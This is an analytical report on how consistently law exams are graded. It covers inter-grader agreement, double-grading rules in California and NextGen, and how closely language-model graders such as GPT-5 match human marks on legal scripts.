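Reviews of rubrics in education are consistent with the Munich experiment. Nagl reports that Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review, *The use of scoring rubrics*, found that rubrics increase agreement between graders, especially if they are analytic, task-specific, and accompanied by sample answers or training. Reddy and Andrade's *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010) found that rubrics can lead graders to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work. It also reports that clear and appropriate language is a central concern for validity.

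These conditions matter because markers can use the same criteria but apply different standards. The UK Centre for Legal Education's *Exploring comparative marking* describes a 2004 project, funded by the centre, in which James Hanlon and three colleagues tested whether first-year law students would get consistent grades at four universities. Times Higher Education reported on an early stage of the project under the headline "Study finds gulf in law paper marking". Nagl concludes that shared criteria did not make the marking consistent without moderation, in which markers compare their marks and settle differences.

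Experience doesn't reliably make graders agree. Times Higher Education's *Examiners give hugely different marks* (2015) describes an experiment with 24 academics from 20 British universities, all of whom had worked as external examiners, who check standards at other institutions. Each marked five pieces of student work that universities had originally placed on the border between an upper and a lower second-class degree. Many gave very different marks to the same work. Differences between graders do the most harm on borderline work, though such work is also a hard test of agreement.

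The Munich scheme went beyond a list of criteria by specifying how much each part of the solution was worth and how many points were needed to pass. Two examiners who both value "sound legal reasoning" can still disagree about the weight of each part and the pass mark.

### Severity

*A study of hard-to-mark responses* uses a classification by Black and Newton that helps explain why no rubric removes all disagreement. They distinguish procedural errors (such as leaving a page unmarked), attentional errors, uncertainty about what to infer from an answer, and uncertainty about how the standard is defined. A better rubric mainly reduces the last of these. It can't keep a tired grader from missing a sentence, and it only partly helps her decide whether a clumsy sentence shows understanding.

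Graders also differ in how strict they are. Two of Hufeld's graders, T and U, marked the same ten scripts. T gave the higher mark every time, by 3.7 points on average, and passed all ten, while U failed five.

In Hufeld's full table of marks, differences in severity account for only about 30% of the variance in the marks for a given script, though such cases make severity look like the main problem. The rest comes from graders who like one paper more and another less than their colleagues do. Severity would be easy to correct by adjusting each grader's marks, but even a perfect correction would lower the typical standard deviation only from about 1.9 points to 1.6.

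In Strecker and colleagues' experiment, the point scheme reduced differences in severity, but the strictest and most lenient graders still averaged almost two points apart. Grading software also varies in severity. The University of Passau compared about 140 marks from each of three systems with human grades. On average, DeepWrite was about half a point stricter than the humans, while a system from a legal-education institute was about 0.8 points more lenient. Changing software could therefore change a university's pass rate even if students performed equally well.

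### Order, length and handwriting

A mediocre script may look better after a terrible one, and a grader may be harsher at the end of a long day. Strecker and colleagues list hunger, stress and the order of scripts among the proven influences on human grading, but for this they cite a study of judges' decisions in court, not of examiners. Hufeld leaves the effects of a script's position in the pile and of the previous mark to future research.

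His own design allows a rough check for one such effect. Two groups of graders marked the same five scripts, but only one group's pile also included an outstanding paper. If that paper had made the others look worse, their marks should have been lower in that pile. Instead, the five scripts averaged 6.9 with the outstanding paper and 6.0 without it. Because different people marked the two piles, ordinary differences in severity could explain the gap or hide a contrast effect. Giving each grader the scripts in a different random order would prevent any such effect from always hurting the same candidate.

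The evidence on length is mixed. Klein and Hart's correlation of .56 means that length could statistically account for about 31% of the variation in the professors' average marks. Strecker and colleagues found no correlation between word count and grade in their 16 typed scripts, but a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in a sample that small. Neither result isolates the effect of length itself, which would require graders to mark two versions of an answer with the same content, one of them padded.

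A rubric gives some protection against padding, which earns nothing if no row gives points for it. But it also gives candidates a different reason to write more, because mentioning every conceivable issue makes them more likely to include the listed ones. Unless the rubric deducts points for irrelevant or contradictory material, a long answer can still gain from its length.

Handwriting mattered less in the American data. Its correlation of .25 corresponds to about 6% of the variation, some of which may reflect real differences between candidates with neat and untidy handwriting. *On Writing Legibly* (Greifeneder and colleagues, 2010), experimental work cited by Nagl, found that readers systematically judge legible text more favourably. Typed exams remove this problem completely, which no rubric can do, but they do little to improve overall agreement between graders, as the spread among Hufeld's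 typed scripts shows.

### Seeing an earlier grade

Nagl reports that in double grading, a second grader who has seen the first mark tends to give a mark closer to it. The two marks then look more reliable than they are.

If two graders each have a typical error of 1.85 points, as in Hufeld's experiment, and work independently, their marks differ by about 2.1 points on average, and their combined mark has a typical error of 1.3. If the second grader instead sees the first mark and moves halfway towards it, the average difference halves to about one point, so the graders appear to agree more closely. But the typical error of their combined mark rises to about 1.5, because the first grader's opinion now makes up three quarters of it.

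Showing the second grader the first mark also weakens the safeguard for disputed papers. Under a rule like Bavaria's, a script that two graders independently mark 4 and 8 goes to a third. If the second grader sees the 4 and settles on 6, the marks differ by only two points, and the candidate gets a 5 without a third reading. A detailed rubric may give the second grader firmer grounds for keeping her own mark, but hiding the first mark until she has finished is simpler and takes almost no extra work.

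## What exam boards' own records show

Hufeld could ask 15 people to mark one script, but an exam board with thousands of candidates can have each answer read only once or twice. Boards' records therefore cover far more answers than the experiments do but contain less information about each. They also show how graders perform with training and supervision, which Hufeld's graders did not have.

### California's second reading

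The State Bar of California's *California Bar Exam Grading* describes the procedure in force in June 2026. Graders first calibrate in three sessions. They mark 15 real answers, agreeing on each mark before going on to the next, and then mark 25 more alone. At the second session they settle any significant disagreements and mark another 10 answers. At the third they mark 10 more to check that their standards have not shifted. After grading, only candidates near the pass mark receive a second reading.

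The written marks and the multiple-choice score produce a total out of 2,000, which decides what happens next:

| Total after one reading | Result |
|---|---|
| 1390 or more | The candidate passes. |
| At least 1350 but below 1390 | Different graders read all the written answers again. The candidate passes if the two totals average at least 1390. |
| Below 1350 | The candidate fails. |

A candidate with 1380 needs at least 1400 on the second reading, and one with 1350 needs 1430. A candidate with 1349 gets no second reading and cannot ask for one, because California reconsiders grades only for clerical errors. California justifies this policy partly by pointing out that it has already regraded everyone in the middle band, but a candidate with 1349 falls just below that band.

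The rule corrects bad luck but not good luck. Suppose grading errors in the total follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Two candidates have true scores 10 points above and 10 points below the pass mark:

| Wrong result | One reading for everyone | California's rule | Average of two readings for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score 1400, fails | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| True score 1380, passes | 31% | 38% | 24% |

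California's rule protects stronger candidates better than a second reading for everyone would, and it costs less. But it passes weaker candidates more often than a single reading would, because candidates with unlucky first totals get a second reading while lucky first totals stand. That is a reasonable choice if wrongly excluding a competent lawyer is worse than admitting one who falls slightly short.

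The rule can miss large errors too. If one grader badly misreads an essay and the mistake lowers a total from 1400 to 1340, nobody reads the essay again. A second reading also can't correct for a standard that both sets of graders apply too strictly, or for an unlucky choice of questions.

### How NextGen checks its graders

NextGen gives every written answer two readings, so lucky and unlucky candidates get the same treatment. Light and colleagues and NCBE describe these steps:

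1. Before grading a question, each grader marks 5 to 10 calibration answers.
2. The software removes candidates' names and hides pre-scored answers among the live ones.
3. Two graders mark each answer independently.
4. Adjudication, by a team leader or by the graders together, settles marks that differ by more than a set amount.
5. Supervisors watch each grader's marks and disagreements as they come in, and can order a grader to recalibrate.

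The hidden pre-scored answers can reveal a problem that double grading misses. If two graders both become harsher during the week, their marks still agree with each other but fall below the pre-set scores. However, NCBE chooses hidden answers that clearly represent their score, so a grader can do well on them and still be unreliable on the muddled answers that cause most arguments.

NCBE added these checks gradually. Light and Shoemaker (2026) recall that graders in the early trials worked from spreadsheets and did not calibrate. Double grading of every answer began with the full-length prototype exam in October 2024, and live monitoring with the beta test in January 2026.

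In its *NextGen Research Brief*, NCBE expects double grading of the new exam to take about as many hours as single grading of the older one, once graders know the new format. Even so, McWilliams (2025), NCBE's chief product officer, wrote that the organisation was exploring double grading for only some questions. Measurement Inc. warns in *The Quest for Consistency* that double grading only some answers, and resolving disagreements only on those, risks unfairness. If an answer has only one reader, an error that a second reader might have caught stays in the candidate's score.

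### Agreement between graders in the test runs

In the January 2024 field test, 61 graders marked 37,000 written responses, by NCBE's count. Two people graded 11,127 of the responses, and 3,378 of those (30%) needed adjudication. NCBE gives the double-graded share as 44%, although 11,127 is 30% of 37,000. The figures roughly agree if NCBE counted each double-graded response twice in the 37,000.

McWilliams reports that adjudication fell from 39% in the field test to 25% in the prototype. NCBE's own figures are 30% and 20%. The rates were evidently calculated differently, but both sources show a drop of about a third. Prototype graders also matched the marks on the hidden answers 90% of the time on average. Better rubrics and training probably helped, but NCBE changed several things between the two tests and did not isolate the effect of each.

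The beta test was a rehearsal of the complete exam. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Beta Test* (2026) refers to more than 64,000 responses, which again appears to count each answer twice, since the detailed results cover 32,411. This is how often the two graders' marks were close enough to avoid adjudication:

| Type of question | Prototype, October 2024 | Beta, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tasks | 95% | 77% |
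| Legal research task, short answers | 82% | 88% |
| Legal research task, longer answer | 88% | 92% |
| Counseling sets (advising a client) | 75% | 78% |
| Drafting sets (writing or editing a document) | 93% | 97% |
| All answers | 80% | 81% |

Agreement rose slightly on four types of question but fell sharply on the ordinary performance tasks, where the share needing adjudication rose from 5.5% to 22.7%. Performance tasks, including the legal research ones, carry 30% of the exam score. The Bar Examiner (2026), NCBE's magazine, nevertheless describes adjudication rates as consistent with the prototype's or modestly lower. NCBE's full report mentions the exception but still lists "stable or improved reconciliation rates" among its conclusions.

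One possible cause is the way graders worked together. NCBE introduced grading teams for the beta, and teams that met several times to align their marking sent far fewer answers to adjudication than teams that met only at the end or not at all. Regular meetings may well help, but careful graders may be more willing to attend them. The tasks may also have been harder to grade. Only an experiment that assigned some teams to meet and others not to could separate these explanations.

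The percentages may also overstate agreement, because they count marks that differ by a tolerated amount as agreement and don't correct for chance. NCBE's beta report gives "interrater coefficients" from about .77 to .97, but these match the lowest and highest percentages in the table. They therefore appear to be raw agreement rates, which aren't comparable with the ICCs and kappas from the grading experiments.

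The clearest success of double grading in the beta was that it helped supervisors find one grader whose criteria did not match the rubric. They found the problem because agreement on four counseling questions had fallen to between 47% and 56%. If the grader's partner had misread the rubric in the same way, the two would have agreed and double grading would not have exposed the error.

### Reliability and pass/fail decisions

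NCBE reports a reliability of .87 for the whole beta exam, including the multiple-choice questions, compared with .90 for the prototype. The beta figure is just below the .90 usually expected of a high-stakes test. The candidates' scores were closer together in the beta exam, with a standard deviation of 32.6 instead of 35. This alone would lower the reliability to about .88, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the grading got worse. The standard error of measurement hardly changed, rising from 11.3 to 11.5 points on a scale from 500 to 750.

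The standard error can be used to estimate roughly how consistent the pass/fail decisions are. If scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of the beta candidates would get the same pass/fail result on a second exam of the same kind, for any pass mark between 610 and 620. Many of these candidates scored near the pass mark, and the estimate includes luck with the questions as well as grading error.

A state's choice of pass mark matters just as much. In the beta, 61.0% of candidates would have passed at 610 and 47.5% at 620. This ten-point gap is less than one standard error, so the exam cannot reliably distinguish a candidate who scores 610 from one who scores 620, the two ends of the recommended range.

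The written part of the older bar exam was much less reliable by itself. Albanese gives figures for the states that used the uniform exam:

| Sitting | States | Lowest reliability | Average | Highest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | 14 | .62 | .73 | .82 |
| February 2016 | 17 | .48 | .72 | .77 |

These figures measure whether candidates would keep the same order on a different set of essays and performance tests. They reflect the small number of questions as well as the graders. None of the states reached .90, but all of them also used the more reliable multiple-choice score in the pass decision.

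The beta candidates had all taken the bar exam six months earlier, and nothing depended on their new scores. Candidates who have prepared for months may write fuller answers, which could be easier or harder to grade. Public accounts of the first live sitting, in July 2026, have so far covered its delivery, not its grading. Hill reports that 171 candidates in Washington took a makeup exam on 3 September and that the state offered others admission without an exam. NCBE had found no technology failures that stopped anyone from finishing the beta, so a successful beta is limited evidence about a live exam. NCBE plans to compare agreement and adjudication rates from the early sittings with those from the test runs, which should show whether the problem with performance tasks was temporary.

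### Whether a score means the same in every state

The uniform exam lets candidates transfer a score between states, which is fair only if they would have scored about the same in either one. Foster and Gutowski doubt that they would. Texas tests more than 3,000 people a year from many law schools, while New Mexico has one law school and had 196 candidates in July 2024. Under relative grading, the same essay could rank differently in the two groups. They also object to scaling essay marks to the multiple-choice results, because the two formats test different skills.

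NCBE published its main answer about ten years before their article. In *It's All Relative*, Gundersen (2016) accepts that an essay looks better in a weak group but explains that scaling compensates, because a weak group also has a lower multiple-choice average. She adds that candidates' total multiple-choice and written scores correlate above .80 after correction for unreliability.

Weaker competition on the written section can compensate for a lower state average on the multiple-choice test. In July 2015, those averages ranged from about 135 to 147. Suppose Maya's written answers are average in the strongest state, which gives her a scaled written score of 147. In the weakest state, with a standard deviation of 15, she would need to be 0.8 standard deviations above the written average to get the same score. She will be if candidates there are as far behind in writing as they are on multiple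 choice. If they write relatively well and she is only 0.4 standard deviations above average, she gets 141.

Maya's score is therefore portable only if the gap between the states is about the same in both formats. A high correlation makes this more plausible but does not prove it, since people who do well in one format can also do well in the other even when one state's candidates are better at essays overall. Albanese acknowledges that graders in one state would have to mark another state's essays to show how scores would change. He argues instead that candidates could not exploit any difference, because states moved by up to eight places in the ranking of multiple-choice averages between two sittings. That is a good answer to the fear that candidates will shop around for an easy state, but it doesn't help a candidate who got a lower score because she took the exam where she lived.

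Foster and Gutowski's argument that a bell curve implies a planned share of failures is weaker, because NCBE equates the multiple-choice test across sittings and states set a fixed pass mark on the resulting scale. If every candidate improved on both parts, more would pass, even if the scores still formed a bell curve.

NextGen's absolute rubrics remove the comparison with other candidates that Foster and Gutowski dislike, but states still have different pass marks and the new exam is still linked to the old one. NCBE based its recommended range partly on people who had taken both exams. Foster and Gutowski object that these volunteers were tired, out of practice and paid to attend. The beta results, published after their article, give this objection some support. In the beta, a given score on the old exam corresponded to a lower NextGen score than it had in the prototype. NCBE attributes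 the shift to differences in effort on a test with no consequences. If that is right, the volunteers' motivation can affect the comparison used, in part, to set the pass mark. NCBE kept the range because it had other evidence, including the expert panel's judgments.

### Gaps between groups of candidates

Exam records can also show gaps in marks between groups. In the beta, men earned an average of 64% of the available credit on a question and women 59%. White candidates averaged 65%, Asian candidates 58%, Latino candidates 56% and Black candidates 54%. These gaps alone don't show whether graders were biased. The groups may have differed in preparation, schooling, money or time to study, and the volunteers may not represent everyone who takes the exam.

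NCBE checked for gender bias by comparing how men and women with similar overall results scored on each question. It flagged less than 1% of the questions in each category and concluded that biased questions did not explain the gap. This method detects a question that is unusually hard for women, but it would miss graders marking all women's written answers slightly low, because the women's overall results would fall too and they would be compared with weaker men. Hiding names makes such marking less likely, though writing style can still influence a grader.

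Comparing the gaps on written and multiple-choice questions would help, since software scores multiple-choice answers without judging anyone's style. But a larger gap on the written questions wouldn't prove bias. In the field test, recent graduates whose first language was English scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on legal writing and drafting than those with another first language. It's impossible to tell from the marks alone whether that difference reflects clearer drafting, which the exam is supposed to reward, graders who undervalue sound legal work in awkward English, or both.

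Germany's records are just as hard to interpret. The Federal Office of Justice publishes results by state, and both the failure rate and the share of high grades in the second state exam vary considerably between states. A state with low grades may have stricter examiners, harder questions or weaker candidates. Even if two states set the same questions, their candidates and examiners would still differ.

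*Geschlechts- und Herkunftseffekte bei der Benotung juristischer Staatsprüfungen* (Towfigh, Traxler and Glöckner, 2018) analysed exam records from North Rhine-Westphalia. Women and candidates whose names suggested a foreign origin received lower marks on average. Written scripts in German state exams normally carry a number instead of a name, so a grader is unlikely to react to the name itself, but examiners meet the candidate in the oral exam. Researchers can compare candidates with the same school grades, but those candidates may have had very different years at university, and biased marking could also have affected their school grades.

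Graders in two states could instead mark the same scripts without knowing where they came from. If one group consistently gave lower marks, the difference would have to come from the graders. To test for bias by name, researchers could attach different names at random to copies of the same script. Any systematic difference in the marks would be an effect of the name, but the result would apply only to live exams in which graders can see who wrote the answer.

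## Automated graders compared with humans on candidates' scripts

Old exam scripts are useful for testing grading software because people have already marked them. Researchers have a language model mark the scripts and compare its marks with the human ones. How much they learn depends on who gave the human marks and whether that person had already seen the model's marks.

### Four American law-school finals

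The largest such test in law, *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), used 205 students' scripts from final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations at top-30 American law schools. The researchers wanted to know whether professors could use an existing model as it was, so they did not build a specialised system. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, the project grew out of a trial by Eric Posner, one of the six authors. Months after his students had received their contracts grades, he and a research assistant ran the scripts through ChatGPT with little guidance, and its marks correlated highly with his.

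The professors had given all the scripts their real grades before the experiment, so the model's marks could not have influenced theirs. Cope and colleagues then had GPT-5 grade the scripts under different instructions, though newer models have since surpassed it. In the ABA Journal podcast *Generative AI Is Now Capable of Grading Law School Exams* (2026), co-author Daniel Schwarcz describes the main method, in which the model receives the question, the student's answer and the professor's rubric, and fills in the rubric.

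Nagl reports the correlations with the professors' marks. The last column converts them into rankings, assuming that marks follow a bell curve:

| Instructions to the model | Correlation, lowest to highest exam | Pairs of students ranked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompt, no rubric | .66 to .80 | 27% to 20% |
| Professor's rubric in compressed form | .78 to .93 | 22% to 12% |

Even with a correlation of .93, the model and the professor would disagree about which student did better in one out of every eight pairs. Most of those pairs would have similar marks, but where a professor grades on a curve, a small change in rank can move a student across a grade boundary.

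The highest correlation, .93, also implies that the professor graded consistently, because errors in the human marks limit the correlation. Unless the model shared those errors, the professor's marks must have had a reliability of at least .86 (.93 squared). The professors' marks in Klein and Hart's experiment had a reliability of only .58.

But the model and the professor both used the professor's own rubric, so a high correlation shows only that GPT-5 can apply one professor's standard, not that a colleague would weigh the issues in the same way. Posner similarly says that the more structured the rubric, the more closely the model approximates a particular professor's approach.

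Asking the model to score each rubric element separately did not raise the correlation, and neither did giving it the rubric and having it compare answers in pairs. A professor who only needs a ranking can therefore ask for a total score. The most detailed rubric gave the highest agreement, but Nagl treats this as a hypothesis because it comes from only four exams.

Matching totals don't guarantee accurate feedback, because two graders can give the same total for different reasons. Suppose a professor and a model both give the café answer 6 out of 10, but the model awards the foreseeability point that the professor withheld and withholds a breach point that the professor awarded. The student would then get wrong advice on two rows of the rubric. Schwarcz says that he and his colleagues focused on the overall score and that he would like to test agreement on individual rubric items next.

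One professor regraded one question, which provided a human benchmark. The professor's two sets of marks were closer to each other than to the model's, but Cope and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. A single question is too little evidence to rule out a difference. The benchmark is also demanding, because a professor brings the same opinions to both readings. Another professor might well have agreed with the first less closely than GPT-5 did. Schwarcz himself said in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) that researchers do not yet know whether models grade exams as reliably as people do.

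Reports from professors who already use such software are weaker evidence. In ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, Jack Graves of Syracuse University says he finds no meaningful statistical difference between ChatGPT's scores and his own. However, he wrote the rubrics together with the software, gave it assignments he had already graded, and now lets it grade first and spot-checks the results. Some of the agreement may therefore come from Graves following ChatGPT.

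Schwarcz recommends the reverse order, with the professor grading first and then using the model to look for discrepancies. This order also produces better data. If the two marks on a script differ sharply, a colleague could reread it without knowing who gave which mark, and over many scripts the results would show whether the professor or the model makes more of the large errors. The procedure would miss errors that both made.

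### German scripts with and without a marking scheme

In an earlier German experiment, Wendlinger and colleagues used Llama-3 and Mixtral, two freely available models, to grade case solutions in criminal law. The models saw a few graded examples but no sample solution or rubric. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best correlation with the human marks was about .06 and that others were negative. Partial credit and step-by-step reasoning didn't help, and Wendlinger's team concluded that grading criminal-law exams was too complex for language models.

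*GradeLegal* returns to this question with 27 models and two sets of scripts. The first consists of 71 take-home solutions to one criminal case, from the dataset Wendlinger's team had used. The second is the 16 public-law scripts from Strecker and colleagues' experiment in Munich. Each model graded every script three times under each of four conditions: with the marking scheme, with the sample solution, with both, or with neither. These are some of the results, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), with criminal law first and public law second:

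| Model | Neither | Scheme only | Solution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .31 / .58 | .56 / .85 | .39 / .79 | .60 / .91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .16 / .57 | .48 / .86 | .43 / .68 | .57 / .88 |
| GPT-5.1 | .18 / .60 | .15 / .40 | .15 / .47 | .09 / .36 |
| GPT-5.2 | .31 / .36 | .30 / .69 | .47 / .62 | .43 / .87 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | .00 / .01 | .07 / .18 | .03 / .12 | .06 / .17 |

The last row suggests that the missing scheme was not the only reason for the earlier failure. Llama 3.3, a later version of one of Wendlinger's models, stayed close to zero in criminal law even with the scheme and the solution, whereas GPT-5 reached .31 without either. Automated graders need both a capable model and the examiner's materials.

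GPT-5 gained more from the scheme than from the sample solution, although the solution contains more law. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that a clear structure matters more than detail. A sample solution describes an excellent answer but does not specify how many points a mediocre one deserves. Without that information, a model has to guess how severely to mark on the 18-point scale, and a wrong guess lowers QWK. GPT-5.2 is an exception in criminal law, where it did better with the solution alone than with the scheme alone or with both.

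In public law, GPT-5.1 had the highest agreement with human marks of any model when given neither document, but its agreement fell with each addition, to .36 with both. This contradicts Al Zubaer and colleagues' statement that performance improves steadily as models receive more information. The cause may be a setting rather than the model itself, because they ran every model with its provider's default settings. In either case, an examiner who replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 without changing the instructions would have seen agreement on the same 16 scripts fall from .91 to .36. Examiners therefore need to repeat the comparison with human marks whenever they change the model.

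### How to read the .91 and the .60

GPT-5's QWK of .91 in public law equals the agreement between Heidebach, who designed the exam, and the assistants who graded with his scheme. Al Zubaer and colleagues say that the model matched human agreement, which is accurate for these scripts, but there were only 16 and the researchers call the result preliminary. If QWK is treated like an ordinary correlation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .76 to .97. The researchers also tried 108 combinations of model and instructions, so the best figure is probably partly due to luck. GPT-5 came first in criminal law too, which makes it less likely that luck explains the whole result.

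Heidebach alone gave the human marks, and he also wrote the scheme that the model used. As with the American professors, the comparison therefore measures how well the model follows the examiner. That is partly the aim in a German exam, where examiners set their own standards, but it is less reassuring for a candidate whose examiner has unusual opinions.

The lower figure of .60 in criminal law does not prove that criminal law is harder to grade. The two sets of scripts differ in almost every other respect:

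| | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Take-home, several months, any research materials | Five-hour mock exam, statute books only |
| Average length | about 6,600 words | about 1,500 words |
| Source of the human marks | Research assistants | The instructor who set the exam |
| Author of the marking scheme | Another legal expert, afterwards, from the instructor's guidance | The instructor |

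Any of these differences could lower agreement. The assistants had the instructor's sample solution but did not grade with the later scheme, so GPT-5 applied weights they may never have used. Al Zubaer and colleagues also have no figure for how closely the assistants agreed with one another. If the assistants' reliability was as low as that of Klein and Hart's professors, even an error-free grader's agreement with them would reach only about .76, and .60 would look much better.

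Examiners will care more about the size of the errors. With both documents, GPT-5 was at least two grade points away from the human mark on 58% of the criminal-law scripts and 33% of the public-law scripts. QWK could still reach .91 in public law because the grades ran from 1 to 15, and a two-point error lowers QWK very little when grades are spread that widely.

Combining models helped some of the weaker ones. The median of three large open models reached .88 in public law, compared with .79 for the best of the three alone, but in criminal law the gain was only from .45 to .47. A university can run open models on its own computers, without sending students' scripts to an outside company.

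### Three blind graders for each answer

When an answer has only one human mark and the machine's mark differs, it is unclear whether the machine is wrong. For *BenGER*, a set of German legal tasks for testing language models, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had three people independently grade each answer in a validation set, without knowing who or what had written it. The set has 45 answers to 15 exam-style cases. People wrote 15 of the answers unaided and 15 with help from AI tools, and models wrote the other 15.

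GPT-5.4-mini, a small and cheap model, graded the same answers using the same ten general criteria as the human graders, such as the correctness of the result, the application of law to facts, and organisation. It also received the case and a sample solution. The criteria add up to 100 points, and a fixed table converts the total to the 18-point scale.

On the 30 answers by people, the model's marks correlated at .76 with the average of the three graders, and Cohen's kappa for pass or fail was .60. The single-grader ICC was .63 across all 45 answers, .71 for unaided answers and .46 for AI-assisted ones. One possible reason for the drop is that AI help made the answers more alike.

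The .76 and the .63 are not directly comparable, because the first compares the model with an average of human graders and the second compares single graders with each other. If a single human grader has a reliability of .63, the scores of another equally reliable human should correlate at about .73 with that average, and those of an error-free grader at about .91. GPT-5.4-mini therefore performed roughly like another human grader on the panel.

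Nagl and colleagues also ran a formal replacement test. For each human grader, it checks whether the model's marks are at least as close as that grader's to the other graders' marks, with an allowance in the model's favour because it is cheaper. GPT-5.4-mini could replace three of the five graders on the human-written answers, which is enough to pass, but none on the AI-written answers. One of the other five models tested also passed on the human-written answers. These results are uncertain because there were so few graders. The researchers give a 95% interval from .15 to .95 for the share of graders that GPT-5.4-mini could replace, and call the result a promising direction.

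The standard it met is also fairly modest. The allowance reflects the level of the graders, who were around the stage of the first state exam. Grading as well as one of them is useful for practice exams, but it is not grading as well as an experienced state examiner. Nagl and colleagues state that they have not validated the method for grading students.

Their data suggest that GPT-5.4-mini gave AI-assisted answers higher marks mostly for quality that people see too, rather than because it favours text that another model helped to write. Across all 220 answers by people, it gave AI-assisted work an average of 15.7 points out of 100 more than unaided work. On the 30 answers that the blind human graders marked, they gave AI-assisted work 13.6 points more. But the interval around the human figure runs from −1.2 to 29.5, so the model could still have a moderate bias.

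The model and the humans disagreed most about presentation and about results that candidates had reached by a different route from the sample solution. The second kind of disagreement matters more in law. A grader with a single sample solution is least dependable when marking a candidate like Clara, who defensibly concluded that there was no contract.

### Strong scripts and short essays

Brazil's detailed point tables should suit automated grading, because they leave few decisions to the grader. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* compares the marks given by OpenAI's o1 model with the official scores and describes the alignment as reasonable. According to Nagl, the comparison covers three scripts, and the average error per item was between .04 and .28.

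All three candidates had passed, so the researchers had no low-scoring scripts. This is a serious gap because a model that marked everyone generously would look accurate on good scripts, and its mistakes would appear only on weak ones. The study therefore did not test whether o1 would give a low mark to a confidently written petition that sought the wrong remedy from the wrong court.

Much larger samples exist for school exams. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used 781 essays by year 9 pupils and 764 by year 12 pupils from a national trial exam in Estonia. Two people had marked each essay. The models received the official rubric and the essay, but no graded examples. Karjus and colleagues report that automated scoring can perform comparably to human markers, and that the automated scores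 tend to fall within the range of human scores.

A machine mark is more likely to fall between the two human marks when the humans disagree widely. One essay got 19 points out of 27 from one marker and 0 from the other, possibly because of a data error, so almost any machine mark up to 19 would have fallen within the range. The researchers also kept essays of only a few words, which are easy to mark and raise agreement without testing much judgment.

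The human benchmark is also imperfect in the real exam. In 2024, 8.5% of the 7,672 essays in the upper secondary exam needed a third marker because the first two differed by more than 30%. Of 96 appeals, 60% led to a higher score. Candidates appeal when they think they have been unlucky, so this doesn't mean that most marks were too low, but it makes agreement with the official score an uncertain sign of accuracy.

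The Estonian result supports the idea that a model can apply a written rubric to many scripts in a small language. It is less informative about professional exams, because the essays have a nominal length of 200 or 400 words and the rubric includes spelling, punctuation and vocabulary. A model can grade those features well without being able to tell whether an unusual legal argument is sound.

### Generosity and the pass mark

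Researchers have often suspected that language models mark too leniently. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison from a psychology course in which the AI's marks were more lenient than the instructors' and did not agree with them. Karjus and colleagues cite some research that found a positive bias in models and some that found overly cautious scoring.

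The legal studies do not show a consistent direction either:

| Study | Scripts by people | Human marks | Was the model more generous? | Pass/fail results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cope and colleagues | 205 | The professor's original marks | The correlations cannot show this | The correlations cannot show this |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues, public law | 16 | The instructor's marks | GPT-5 was: 60% of marks too high, 10% too low | Errors given in grade points |
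| Al Zubaer and colleagues, criminal law | 71 | Research assistants' marks | GPT-5 was not: 45% too high, 43% too low | Errors given in grade points |
| Nagl and colleagues | 30 | Average of three blind graders | GPT-5.4-mini was not, on average | Kappa of .60 |
| *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* | 3 | Official scores | The average error has no direction | All three candidates had passed |

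The same model can grade generously on one exam and neutrally on another, as GPT-5 did. Models also differ from each other. In criminal law, the median grade from the three large open models was too high on about two thirds of the scripts. When Nagl and colleagues had six models grade the same AI-written answers, the share that passed ranged from 58% to 88%. An exam office that chose a model for its high correlation with human grades could change the pass rate without noticing.

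Even a shift of one point can change many results. Suppose a large group of candidates has an average of 6.4 points and a spread of 3.9, the same as the 16 public-law scripts, and the pass mark is 4. If a grader gives each candidate one point too many, everyone who deserved a 3, about 7% of the group, will pass.

Kappa is more useful to candidates than a correlation, although a count of changed results would be clearer. If 50% to 70% of the 30 answers passed, a kappa of .60 means the model and the human average disagreed about five or six of them. Some of those disagreements may be due to human error.

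An examiner can correct a constant shift only after measuring it. In *BenGER*, the model's marks for human-written answers averaged almost exactly the same as the human marks, but individual marks typically differed by 10.8 points out of 100. With errors of that size and 30 answers, the true average difference could be up to about 5 points in either direction, or roughly one and a half grades near the pass mark. Narrowing that to half a grade would take about 250 answers with independent human marks, and the examiner would need a new sample for a different model or a very different exam.

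## Exam rubrics used to grade answers written by AI

Researchers also use examiners' rubrics to test language models as candidates. In these tests, called benchmarks, one model answers legal questions in free text and a second model, the judge, marks the answers against expert-written criteria.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Essays and other written tasks made up half of the score, so the claim depended heavily on how GPT-4's writing was graded, and the essays had not gone through any state's official grading. Eric Martínez later re-evaluated the result and ranked GPT-4 much lower, at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays, according to Nagl.

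Part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison group. Martínez pointed out that the original percentile relied on February sittings, which many people take after failing in July. He compared GPT-4 with first-time candidates instead.

He also criticised the way the essays had been graded. The older bar exam uses relative grading, so someone who marks GPT-4's essays without seeing a state's other answers must guess where they would rank. Small differences in the marker's generosity can then change the percentile a lot. If candidates' totals on six essays had a standard deviation of 6 points, half a point more per essay would lift GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to about the 62nd, and a full point more to the 79th. A fairer test would mix the model's essays, unlabelled, with a state's other answers before grading.

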